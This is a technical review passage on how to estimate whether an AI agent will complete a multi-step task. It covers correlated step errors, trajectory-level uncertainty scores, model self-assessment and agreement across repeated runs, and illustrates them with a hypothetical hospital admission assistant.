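A doctor who hands over a whole admission to the assistant wants to know how likely it is to complete the admission correctly. The simplest estimate multiplies together the assistant's confidence scores for each step. Oh and colleagues note that some models that grade chains of reasoning combine step scores this way. However, Lin and colleagues show that the product can be very inaccurate even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated.

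### Two kinds of calibration

Lin and colleagues define calibration for steps in the ordinary way, meaning that a share p of the steps with confidence p succeed. A trajectory estimate is the probability that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened up to step t. These estimates are calibrated if, for each t separately, a share r of the trajectories that reach step t with an estimate of r go on to succeed.

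Without that last condition, errors at different stages could cancel out. Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance of success to 100 admissions at step 2, of which 80 succeed, and to 100 admissions at step 10, of which 60 succeed. The estimates match the pooled success rate of 70%, but at step 10 they are ten points too high. The two groups differ because the easier admissions have often finished before step 10.

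### One coin and two steps

Lin and colleagues use a hypothetical two-step agent to show that calibrating each step is not enough. Both steps must succeed, and a single toss of a fair coin determines both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of ½ in each is perfectly calibrated, and the product of the two confidences is ¼.

Suppose a task requires two steps, and the same fair coin flip decides whether each step succeeds. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. Each step has a confidence of 50% in both cases, so no rule that uses only those confidences can give the task's correct probability of success in both.

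The hospital assistant's steps can be linked in similar ways. One misreading of the family doctor's letter can make both the summary and the order wrong, just as it can make several claims false. Doing one step well could also make another more likely to fail, if the assistant has a limited number of steps and a thorough search of the records leaves too few to enter the order.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact formula is

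P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. In the coin example, ρ is 1 or −1, which gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 or 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The product is much safer when both steps are reliable. If each succeeds 95% of the time, the product is 0.9025, and the true value must lie between 0.90 and 0.95.

For three or more steps, the success rate of each step and the correlation between every pair are not enough to determine how often the whole task succeeds. Suppose a task requires three steps that depend on two fair coin tosses. Step 1 succeeds if the first coin shows heads, step 2 if the second does, and step 3 if the coins match. Each step succeeds half the time, and no two are correlated. Multiplying the three success rates gives ⅛. But whenever steps 1 and 2 succeed, step 3 does too, so the task succeeds ¼ of the time.

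### The exact product and its approximation

Multiplying does work with the right probabilities. Let q_k be the chance that step k succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. By the chain rule, which Emmenegger and colleagues used for claims, the chance that every step succeeds is

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

however the steps depend on one another. In the coin example, this gives ½ × 1 = ½ if both steps need heads, and ½ × 0 = 0 if the second needs tails.

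The average success rate of a step, p_k, differs from q_k because it also includes runs that had already gone wrong. An agent also can't tell whether its run has been free of errors so far, since an earlier mistake may not appear in its log. Estimating q_k from past runs gets harder as tasks get longer. If each step has a 90% chance of success when every earlier step has succeeded, only 13.5% of runs reach step 20 without an error, so 200 marked runs would leave about 27 for estimating q_20.

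Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong the product of average success rates can be:

|R − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ |q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|.

The error is at most the sum of how much a clean record changes the success rate of each later step. Each change depends on the correlation between the step's success and a clean record up to that point, and on how rare clean records have become. For a step with a 90% success rate and a correlation of 0.1, the change is 0.01 if 90% of runs are still clean and 0.076 if only 13.5% are.

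The limit therefore becomes useless for long tasks. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, but the limit exceeds 1 with 20 steps, a 90% success rate and a correlation of about 0.13 throughout.

### Counting a step as successful only if the task can still succeed

The coin example also depends on what counts as a successful step. So far, a step has counted as successful if it reached its own goal, such as finding the right file. Lin and colleagues consider a stricter label, under which a step succeeds only if the task can still succeed afterwards. If the second step needs tails, a first step that lands on heads reaches its own goal but leaves the task unable to succeed. It therefore counts as a failure under the stricter label, and a confidence of ½ in the first step is no longer calibrated.

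Lin and colleagues conclude that this label removes the problem, though more precisely it removes the need to multiply. If both steps need a coin to land heads, each still succeeds half the time under the stricter label, and the product is still ¼. But the last step's label is now the outcome of the task, so a calibrated confidence in that label is a calibrated score for the task.

Nobody can observe this label during a run. When the assistant misreads "M" as "morning", the admission can still go well if the assistant later opens the arthritis clinic's file, so labelling the misreading correctly would require knowing what could still happen. In a simulation, researchers can restart from the same point many times and count how often the task succeeds, but a hospital can't do this with a patient. Predicting whether the task can still succeed is also no easier than scoring the task in the first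 place.

### Linked steps in a simulated household

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent based on Qwen3.5-9B played 134 games about four times each, with at most 50 steps per run. A planner in the simulation calculates how many actions remain, and a step counted as successful if it did not increase that number.

| Steps | Product of step success rates | Realised share with no backward step | Difference | Limit on the difference |
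|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 | 0.132 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 | 0.135 | 0.757 |

At 50 steps, clean runs (those without a backward step) were about twice as common as the product predicted, because errors were concentrated in fewer runs, leaving more runs with none. The share of clean runs is not the task completion rate, which was 51%.

Errors can bunch because one mistake leads to another or because some games are harder than others. Comparing repeated runs of the same game removes most of the second effect. Under a lenient label for success, this comparison lowered the correlation between a step's success and a clean record from 0.079 to 0.035, so differences in difficulty explained a good part of the original correlation. The correlation within games rose to 0.178 when a step had to be an admissible action, and to 0.395 when it had to make progress. For Llama 3.1 8B,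 the correlations under these two stricter labels were 0.267 and 0.265, but the correlation under the lenient label was not clearly different from zero. The correlation therefore depends heavily on how success is defined, and these results come from one simulation and two fairly small models.

Multiplying the average success rate per step can give the wrong success rate for whole tasks when some tasks are harder than others, even if steps are independent within every task. Suppose half of a hospital's admissions are easy, with a 99% success rate per step, and half are hard, with 90%. The average rate is 94.5%, and multiplying it over 20 steps gives a 32% chance of an admission with no errors. But 82% of the easy admissions and 12% of the hard ones would have no errors, an average of 47%.

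This mixing also complicates research on how success falls with task length. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task, the continuous version of multiplying equal step rates. Later analyses found that success falls more slowly on long tasks and concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. In the invented hospital, 63% of admissions would get through the first ten steps without an error, and 75% of those would get through the next ten, so the risk seems to fall even though it is constant within each admission.

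Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates across tasks of different lengths can't show whether an agent's risk of failure falls during a task, and proposes comparing repeated runs instead. If the risk is constant within each task, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a task twice as long succeeds. In public data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, there was no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, the evidence pointed against a falling risk, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

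### Overconfidence in chained questions

An agent doesn't know its true success rates, so in practice it multiplies its stated confidences, which adds a second source of error. To measure both sources, Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions. A chain succeeded if all four answers were right. The questions were either maths problems or trivia, and the model answered each chain in one conversation or in separate ones, which gave four conditions of 150 chains each.

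Only the maths problems in a shared conversation showed a positive correlation between errors, of 0.089, and its margin of error barely excluded zero. In that condition, the average product of stated confidences was 0.840. The product of the actual success rates was 0.372, and the model got 0.420 of the chains completely right. The total error therefore splits into two parts:

0.840 − 0.420 = (0.840 − 0.372) − (0.420 − 0.372) = 0.468 − 0.048.

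Overconfidence in the single answers raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the dependence between them lowered it by 0.048. Correcting only for dependence would therefore have made the estimate worse.

Multiplying the scores also magnified the overconfidence. Across the four conditions, the expected calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the product. A simple regression trained on past chains reduced the error for whole chains to 0.04–0.18. It did not model the dependence between answers, so most of the improvement must have come from correcting the overconfidence.

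These questions were unrelated by design. Dependence matters more when each step builds on the last, and in ALFWorld it accounted for an error of 0.132 by step 20. The models were also underconfident about single steps there, so both errors made the product of their confidences too low. If a product of confidences is far too high, and the step outcomes are not negatively correlated, the first thing to check is whether the agent is overconfident about single steps.

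*Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite result, that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than the product predicts. The coin example contradicts its formula, which gives a success rate of at most 0.29 when both steps need heads, while the true rate is 0.50. The paper is right that correlation makes the number of errors vary more between runs, but this happens because errors cluster in some runs, leaving more runs with no errors.

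### Step rates measured outside the task

Multiplying the success rates of single steps can still overestimate success on the whole task if each step was tested alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numerical values and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word. If a model had a constant success rate of 99% per word, 86% of its runs would be free of errors after 15 words, but even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had fewer than 50% of its runs free of errors by then.

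Accuracy fell partly because the conversation grew longer and partly because it contained the models' own mistakes. When the researchers inserted more wrong totals into the conversation, accuracy on later words dropped further. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it.

Multiplying separately measured rates can also be too pessimistic. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs requiring a series of web service calls. Multiplying the success rates on single subtasks gave an expected completion rate of 41.4% for 20-subtask jobs, but the models completed 74.4%. Dependence between subtask outcomes may explain part of this gap. But the grading checked only the last subtask and the earlier ones it depended on, and a typical successful run needed 14 calls. Many of the 20 subtasks were therefore unnecessary,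 so the gap doesn't measure dependence alone.

### Retries and repairs

Even the exact product gives only the chance that every step succeeds. For that to equal the chance that the task succeeds, one failed step must always ruin the task and a run without failed steps must always complete it, but neither holds for real agents.

An agent can retry a failed database query or cancel a wrong order before the nurse gives the drug. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the mistakes in agents' runs. After a first mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks but only 19% of computer-use tasks. The difference came largely from feedback, because a software agent can learn from a failing test that something is wrong.

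The same study shows that mistakes tend to follow one another. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If each step depends only on the one before it, about 95% of steps are right in the long run. Multiplying that rate over 28 steps, the average length of these runs, gives about 25%. The chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.97²⁸, or 43%. If error-free runs always succeeded and agents recovered in 72% of the others, the success rate would be about 84%. The calculation is simplified, but it shows that a product of step rates can be far from the success rate of a task that allows repairs.

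Repairing a mistake doesn't always save the task. In ALFWorld, the remaining plan returned to the length it had before the first error in about 60% of runs with an error, but the agents completed the task in only 10% of those runs with Qwen and 8% with Llama. According to Lin and colleagues, the agents had used too many of their 50 steps undoing the damage.

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for one model. Among template tasks where MiniMax M2.5 made an error, it fixed at least one error in 72% but produced a correct final result in only 7%. The gap was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 on financial models, where the figures were 50% and 45%. Fixing only some errors may not be enough. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that recovered from some of their errors did about as well as those that recovered from none, while those that recovered from all of them completed more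 tasks.

A task can also fail when every step seems to have worked, as with the five morning doses of methotrexate. In 77% of the failed 20-subtask jobs that Wan and colleagues analysed, the agent had made every required change correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Nearly all of these failures came from two of the nine simulated environments, so that figure may not apply elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of the failed runs they studied.

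### When multiplying is acceptable

Multiplying the steps' confidences is reasonable for short tasks with reliable steps, such as the two steps at 95%, provided the confidences are accurate. The possible error grows much larger with more parts, as the earlier twenty-claim calculation showed. Multiplying is therefore reasonable for longer tasks only if the steps are close to independent. Developers can encourage this by checking each step separately or by limiting the information it receives from earlier steps.

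*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this approach to an extreme. Its system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. The system used a separate model call for each move and gave it only the information needed for that move. It sampled answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. It also discarded answers with warning signs, such as a wrong format, because they were more likely to contain errors that several samples shared.

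If each sample is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each move has a 99% chance of being correct and there is no voting, an error is likely within the first hundred moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the chance of completing all the moves without an error is 34%, and with a lead of four it is 99%. The calculation holds only if the samples make errors independently, so it doesn't cover errors that recur across samples. The puzzle also has a known correct sequence of moves, and the system can pass on its exact state after each one, which is rarely true of a hospital admission.

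The hospital can still apply the same principle to a single order. Suppose the assistant gets the interval wrong in 2% of orders and a pharmacist overlooks 5% of those errors. If the pharmacist checks the arthritis clinic's file, the hospital may reasonably multiply these rates and expect 0.1% of orders to go through with a wrong interval. But if the pharmacist reads the same letter with the same ambiguous "M", the 5% no longer applies to orders where the letter misled the assistant, and close to 2% of all orders could go through with a wrong interval.

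## Scoring a whole plan or trajectory

A score for the whole task can estimate the chance of success directly, without combining step scores. The hospital can score the assistant's plan before the assistant acts, or the trajectory after it has finished. Only scoring the plan can prevent the harm, because a pharmacist who sees a low score can still cancel the five morning doses of methotrexate. However, most published results are about finished trajectories.

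### Checking a plan before it runs

A plan is valid if every action is possible when the agent takes it and the final situation meets the goal. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) uses this definition to check plans written by language models. The check relies on a formal model of the task that specifies when each action is possible and what it changes, so a program can follow the plan one action at a time. The language model does not have access to this formal model.

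A hospital could write a rule that allows an order of methotrexate for arthritis only if at least seven days have passed since the last dose. The program would accept Monday's order, add the dose to its simulated chart and then reject Tuesday's order. However, someone has to write the rule, and the program accepts or rejects orders instead of giving a probability. If the record wrongly lists the diagnosis as leukaemia, the program will apply the wrong rule.

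The same paper found little evidence that prompting methods or agent designs make language models competent planners. Two methods that have the model reason or plan before answering raised success by up to 20 points for three of the four models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, no method did better than simply asking for the plan.

A developer without a formal model can ask the language model how confident it is. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a kitchen robot's model for its confidence in each step of its answer and in the answer as a whole. There is reason for caution, because in the multi-step derivation experiment described earlier, the models' ratings of the whole were almost the same as their ratings of the current step.

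Other early estimates are based on the task rather than a plan. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to predict whether a coding agent built on the same model would fix a software fault. The predicting model could read the code but couldn't run or change it. On 100 tasks, the predictions had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro.

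Even an accurate plan score covers only what the agent intends to do. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared a general way of carrying out plans with software designed for each type of plan. The specialised software raised the success rate from 48% to 92% in the simulated household ALFWorld, and from 36% to 44% on software faults. A high plan score offers no protection if the assistant plans a weekly dose and then enters a daily one.

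### Uncertainty over the whole trajectory

Oh and colleagues define a trajectory's uncertainty as joint, meaning that it covers everything the agent does and everything that comes back. If entropy is the measure, the chain rule splits it into a sum:

U(trajectory) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)].

Here E₀ is the task and O₀ is the user's first request. Aᵢ is the action at turn i, Oᵢ is the observation that follows, and Eᵢ is the state of the environment, including the conversation log and the database.

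Uncertainty about later actions can fall as the agent gathers information, but the total over a trajectory can't, because each new turn adds a term that is zero or more. Suppose the assistant thinks the doctor is equally likely to want 10 mg or 15 mg. If it guesses, the order has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats. If it asks first, the doctor's reply has an uncertainty of 0.69 nats and the order that follows has none. The total is the same in both cases, but only the guess can give the patient the wrong dose. A score meant to predict harm therefore has to treat a question differently from an order, and Oh and colleagues call for methods that do so.

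They also require a good score to be lower, on average, for trajectories that succeed. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because an agent with several equally good next steps has high uncertainty but little risk of failure.

The terms for observations are hard to estimate because the replies come from users and tools. When Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate the uncertainty of a simulated customer's messages, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. Many methods therefore measure only the uncertainty of the agent's actions. In the telecoms tasks of τ²-bench, the average uncertainty of actions fell more steeply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones, so a falling score did not indicate that a run would succeed.

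Researchers also lack the data to check uncertainty at each turn. Oh and colleagues surveyed 44 agent benchmarks and found only four that grade every turn. Among the other 40, those that grade only the whole trajectory outnumber those that grade intermediate milestones by about three to one. Most estimators can therefore be trained or tested only on the final outcome.

### Rules for combining turns

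A method that scores each turn needs an aggregation rule to get one number for the trajectory. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports results for three rules: the last turn's confidence, the average and the lowest. The choice of rule can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose run A has confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40, 0.95 and 0.90, and run B has 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.70. Run A ranks higher by the last turn (0.90 to 0.70) and by the average (0.82 to 0.76), but lower by the lowest turn (0.40 to 0.70).

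| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run ranked safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.95 | 0.75 | A |
| Last turn | 0.90 | 0.70 | A |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.76 | A |
| Lowest | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

When one bad turn ruins the task, the lowest per-turn confidence is the natural score for the whole trajectory. But that score penalises an agent for being careful if it notices a gap, becomes unsure, and then asks a good question.

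### Weighting steps and passing doubt forward

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give some steps more weight than others. The method takes the average surprisal of the tokens in each step, Uᵢ, and a weight, Wᵢ, and computes

U = √[(1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²],

where N is the number of steps. This is a root mean square, which responds more strongly to high values than an average does. With equal weights, uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 have an average of 0.30 and a root mean square of 0.46.

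The weights depend on how far the run has drifted from the question and how poorly each action fits the observation that follows. The main version uses a statistical model to sort steps into three states (on track, moderately off track and far off track), which requires people to label steps by hand.

The tests used three sets of questions, which agents running on two Llama 3 models and GPT-4o answered using Wikipedia or Google. SAUP's average AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.67 for the unweighted root mean square and 0.63 for average surprisal without SAUP's combination of steps. A version that used the distances directly, without hand labels, reached 0.73, so the labels added little. Distance may be a poor guide in the hospital, because an order for daily methotrexate uses almost the same words as a request for weekly methotrexate.

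UProp instead asks how much doubt a decision inherits from earlier ones. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty given the earlier decisions + mutual information with the earlier decisions.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the assistant is equally likely to read "M" as "Monday" or "morning", and always orders a weekly dose for "Monday" and a daily dose for "morning". Before it interprets the letter, the uncertainty about the dosing interval is 0.69 nats. Once it settles on "morning", it is certain to order a daily dose, so a score for the order alone is 0. The mutual information between the interpretation and the order is 0.69 nats, and UProp adds this back to the score.

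To estimate the two parts, UProp samples ten full runs and ten possible decisions at every step of each run, or about a thousand decisions for a ten-step task. It estimates the inherited part from how much the alternatives at earlier steps differ from the decision the run continued with. If all ten samples read "M" as "morning", UProp assigns the order no inherited uncertainty, so it misses consistent errors just as semantic entropy does.

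Across five models on Linux tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, which averaged ordinary entropy over the same samples. On questions that needed several searches, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Leaving out inherited uncertainty lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.04–0.07.

A step can depend on a distant earlier step and not on the one just before it. RUPA, which Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Sequence to Structure*, therefore represents the run as a network of events. It links each event to earlier ones by seven kinds of relation, such as repeating an action, extending an earlier line of reasoning or responding to an error message. RUPA bases the initial uncertainty of the agent's own steps on token entropy, and that of the environment's responses on visible trouble, such as an empty result.

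With the default settings, the score for a step is

R = U + 0.7G + 0.3m,

where U is the step's own uncertainty, G is a weighted average of the uncertainty at the events linked to it, and m is a fading average over the whole history. RUPA then combines the step scores into one for the trajectory. Repetition is the strongest kind of link, so RUPA would connect the five morning orders. But the links mainly pass on uncertainty, and if the assistant was sure of every order there is little to pass on.

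Ma and colleagues tested six open models on customer service, command-line tasks and research questions. RUPA's average AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.67 for SAUP, 0.66 for UProp and 0.64 for plain entropy. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of method, since RUPA's average ranged from 0.58 with GPT-OSS-120B to 0.86 with Gemma 4 31B. For MiniMax-M2.7, replacing the links with random ones lowered the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.68, which suggests that the links carry some information.

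### Learning from marked runs

SAUP, UProp and RUPA return scores, not probabilities. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) introduce Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which estimates the probability that a finished run succeeded. The method turns the token probabilities of the whole run into 48 numbers. These describe how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how the run began and ended, and how long it was. A logistic regression, trained on past runs marked as successes or failures, then converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of success.

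The method needs only a few hundred labeled runs. With 100 to 400 runs of a factual question set, the simple regression had lower error than neural networks, and its error varied less. The table compares a sparser version of the regression, which drops uninformative features, with the run's average token probability, adjusted with a standard correction for overconfidence.

| Question set | Calibration error, average token probability | Calibration error, trained method | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, trained method |
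|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (facts) | 0.077 | 0.068 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 0.433 | 0.031 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, calibration is almost perfect but discrimination is still weak.

A trained score may also fail on new kinds of task. When Zhang and colleagues trained the regression on multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.504. Training on a mixture of seven question sets worked better. On GAIA, a set of harder tasks that require planning and tools, it gave a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 after training on GAIA itself, but a lower AUROC (0.65 compared with 0.69).

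The previous method needs token probabilities, but Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin's *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories* uses only the text of the agent's reasoning. A language model compares passages to judge which is more abstract, and a classifier predicts failure from how the level of abstraction rises and falls over the run. Its AUROC for predicting a software agent's failures was 0.89, the highest in this section. The signal didn't work on GPQA's hardest questions or on reasoning by Qwen3-30B, so it too depends on the task and the model.

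### Asking a model to judge the run

An approach that needs less compute is to show a model the transcript and ask whether the task succeeded. The score can be a percentage the model states or the probability it assigns to the word "True".

Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished software patches and estimate each one's chance of success. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex (true rate 35%), 77% for Gemini 3 Pro (22%) and 61% for Claude Opus 4.5 (27%). The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly below that of estimates made before any work began, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. A finished patch can look convincing even if it doesn't work. In one case, the early estimate was 45% because the model didn't know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

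Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches by nearly the same amount, so it didn't help tell them apart. For Claude, the AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. A simple statistical correction of GPT's original estimates reduced its calibration error to 0.01.

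### Comparing repeated runs

Agreement between runs can also serve as a trajectory score. The agent repeats the task several times, and confidence in the original run is the degree to which the other runs match it. As with semantic entropy, the result depends on what counts as a match.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared several definitions of agreement between two runs. One compares only the final messages. Another divides the number of action types that both runs used by the number that either used. If one run searches the record, asks the doctor and enters an order, and another does the same without asking, the agreement is 2/3. Other versions account for how often each action occurs or for the order of the actions. The last has a language model read both transcripts and judge whether they led to the same outcome.

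The definitions differ in which harms they can detect. Comparing sets of action types ignores repetition and the arguments of each call, so a run that orders methotrexate once matches a run that orders it on five mornings, and a run with a weekly order matches one with a daily order. A judge that reads the arguments could tell these runs apart.

Rerunning an agent can be impossible or dangerous if its actions change the outside world. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) therefore restricts its estimator to one finished run, without rerunning the agent. To rerun its assistant, the hospital would have to repeat the admission in a test copy of its systems, with a simulated doctor answering the assistant's questions.

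### A comparison on the same tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan tested token scores, self-assessment and agreement on the same runs. They used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks came from four datasets in which agents use tools over several turns: 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, and 114 retail, 114 telecoms and 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. Each model ran each task once by always taking the most likely token, and three more times by random sampling. They used the scores to predict whether the first run succeeded.

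The table gives the AUROC of the best score of each type, averaged over the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the highest AUROC in any combination.

| Type of score | Versions compared | Extra work per task | Average of the best | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 12 | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | One model call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement of actions | 4 | Three runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
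| Agreement of final messages | 1 | Three runs and six text comparisons | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement of outcomes, judged by a model | 1 | Three runs and three model calls | 0.69 | 0.87 |

These averages favor the types with more versions, because Bouchard and Chauhan picked the best version for each combination after seeing the results. Even if all 12 token scores were useless, the best of them would usually score above 0.5 by chance, so the 0.63 for token scores is weaker evidence than it seems. The 0.02 difference between agreement of actions and judged outcomes doesn't show that comparing actions is better, because its result was the best of four versions, while judged outcomes had only one.

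The aggregation rule could turn a useful token score into a misleading one. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, the probability of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns, but 0.23 when taken from the first turn alone. No rule worked in every case. Of the 240 results for token scores, 91 had an AUROC below 0.5, though only 21 were low enough that they were unlikely to be due to chance.

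Self-assessment also worked better on some tasks than others. The probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.75–0.85 on the function-calling tasks but 0.23–0.66 on the airline tasks. Agreement can fail when a model nearly always fails the task. GPT-4o-mini completed 11% of the telecoms tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, and the AUROC for judged outcomes was 0.34.

Agreement over whole runs was more informative than agreement about the next action. When Bouchard and Chauhan kept the airline transcripts fixed and resampled only GPT-4o-mini's next action, the AUROC was at most 0.59. This is consistent with differences between runs building up over several turns, where a check on one action would miss them.

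The samples are small. Eight of the 20 combinations had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, completed only ten of the 200 function-calling tasks. The typical margin of error was about 0.17 in those eight combinations and 0.10 in the others. On the airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the gap was clearly larger than chance would explain for only one.

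### Why results for propagation disagree

Bouchard and Chauhan also tested five SAUP-based ways of weighting steps. On the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, the best had an average AUROC of 0.43, below chance and below the 0.53 from using only the probability of the last action. SAUP's developers had reported 0.74.

SAUP scored the agent's written reasoning together with its actions, and learned its weights from steps people had labelled. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of each action and had no such labels, so they describe their versions as controls inspired by SAUP, not as a test of the original. SAUP's tasks were questions with short answers, whereas in τ²-bench the agent talks to a customer and changes a database or device settings.

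The weights probably explain little of the gap. The unweighted root mean square had an average AUROC of 0.43 in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiment and 0.67 in SAUP's. The token scores were therefore already uninformative, or slightly misleading, on the τ² tasks, and changing how much each step counts can't add information that the step scores lack.

The benchmark alone doesn't explain it either. When Ma and colleagues ran SAUP on τ² tasks, its AUROC averaged 0.66, compared with 0.65 for plain entropy. Their models were mostly larger, with 26 to 230 billion parameters, and provided their full reasoning. But Ma and colleagues' results also vary. With Qwen3.5-27B, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on retail tasks in a preliminary test, but 0.55 on τ² as a whole in their main comparison.

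The positive results for SAUP, UProp and RUPA come mainly from the teams that developed them. When Ma and colleagues tested SAUP and UProp as rivals, both beat plain entropy by only about 0.03. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend checking any such score on the model and tasks where it will be used. If 5% of admissions go wrong, the hospital would need to mark about 1,000 to collect 50 failures.

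## How early in a task a score becomes informative

A score can prevent harm only if it becomes reliable before the harm happens. Most results for whole trajectories come from finished runs, so they don't show whether a score would have helped in time.

A high AUROC doesn't show that a score becomes informative early. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) distinguishes three jobs for a monitor: judging a finished output, detecting a failure that is under way, and warning before the failure begins. It studies language models that repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. A rule that raises an alarm only when a response hits that limit had an almost perfect AUROC, although it can never give a warning. For the model Apertus 8B, classifiers using different layers of the network all had an AUROC above 0.96, but in the text just before the repetition began,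 the best classifier flagged seven times as much as the worst.

### Research tasks

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores become more informative during a run. Five open models with 27 billion to one trillion parameters answered 646 questions from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which require persistent web searching, and from Humanity's Last Exam. Each model tried every question eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per run. It stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and the researchers computed four more scores from its token probabilities. For runs with at least 11 steps, they then tried to predict the outcome from the first 10% of steps, the first 20%, and so on.

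At the end of a run, the last stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Using the lowest confidence stated so far raised the halfway AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals never outperformed stated confidence alone.

In tests with one of the models, two other prompts about whether the final answer would be right gave the same pattern of weak early scores. The pattern therefore doesn't seem to come from the original prompt's focus on how likely the current step was to find relevant information.

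### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early scores to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, and its confidence was 70% and then 65%. Those scores applied to a search it then dropped in favor of the clue about the Nobel Prize. It later combined the clues, found the right man and reached 95% confidence.

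The researchers counted switches with a program that looks for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". It found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, 70% of runs on the Chinese version and 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. BrowseComp runs averaged 8.5 switches. The true numbers are probably higher, since the program found only 76% of the switches that human annotators marked in a sample.

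The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last switch and was 0.3–0.5 five steps after it. Hard questions cause more switching and might also make early scores less useful, so the researchers repeated the analysis at three levels of difficulty for one model on BrowseComp. The AUROC rose after the last switch at every level, for example from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions.

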